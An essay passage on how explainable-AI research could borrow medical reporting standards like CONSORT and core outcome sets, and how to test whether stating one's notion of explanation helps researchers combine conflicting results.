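Medical journals have long used reporting standards such as CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported most items more completely than trials in other journals. Only a few of the differences were statistically significant, however, and reporting was still often incomplete. Journals chose whether to endorse the checklist, so some of the difference may have come from better editors or authors.

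The evidence suggests that a reporting checklist for XAI would help somewhat, particularly if conferences enforced it. There is less evidence on whether the results could then be combined. Readers can combine complete reports of two heart drug trials if both trials count deaths. But one XAI study might measure the rank correlation of attention weights and another the satisfaction of radiologists, and complete reporting would not make those results comparable. Medical researchers have had a milder version of this problem. They address it separately from reporting, by agreeing on core outcome sets, the minimum outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. The equivalent for XAI would be a few standard tasks for each use, such as choosing a plan after a loan refusal.

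### A test of whether stated notions help

Researchers could begin with the attention dispute. Bibal and colleagues list 22 studies with an identifiable task and type of model. Independent readers could classify each study by its notion of explanation, test and task without seeing its results. If different notions account for much of the conflict, studies in the same class should agree more often than studies that share only the word "attention". Most authors chose their own tasks and models, so many classes would contain only one or two studies, and this could only be a first check.

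A stronger test would use new results. A conference could randomly ask half of its XAI authors to add a statement of their notion, audience, task and claim. Other teams would repeat some of the studies with new models or data, and readers who had seen only the original papers would predict which findings would hold up. Suppose readers are right 60% of the time without the statements, and the organisers hope for 75% with them. They would need about 150 independent predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Predictions by different readers about the same study wouldn't be independent, so the test would need many repeated studies as well as many readers.

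The organisers should also ask readers which pairs of papers they would combine, and check whether the repeated studies in those pairs agree. If readers make better predictions and choose pairs that agree more often when papers state their notion of explanation, that would show that stating it helps researchers combine results. If stating it improved neither, the conflicts would probably come from differences in models, data or tests, and researchers would do more good by standardising those.
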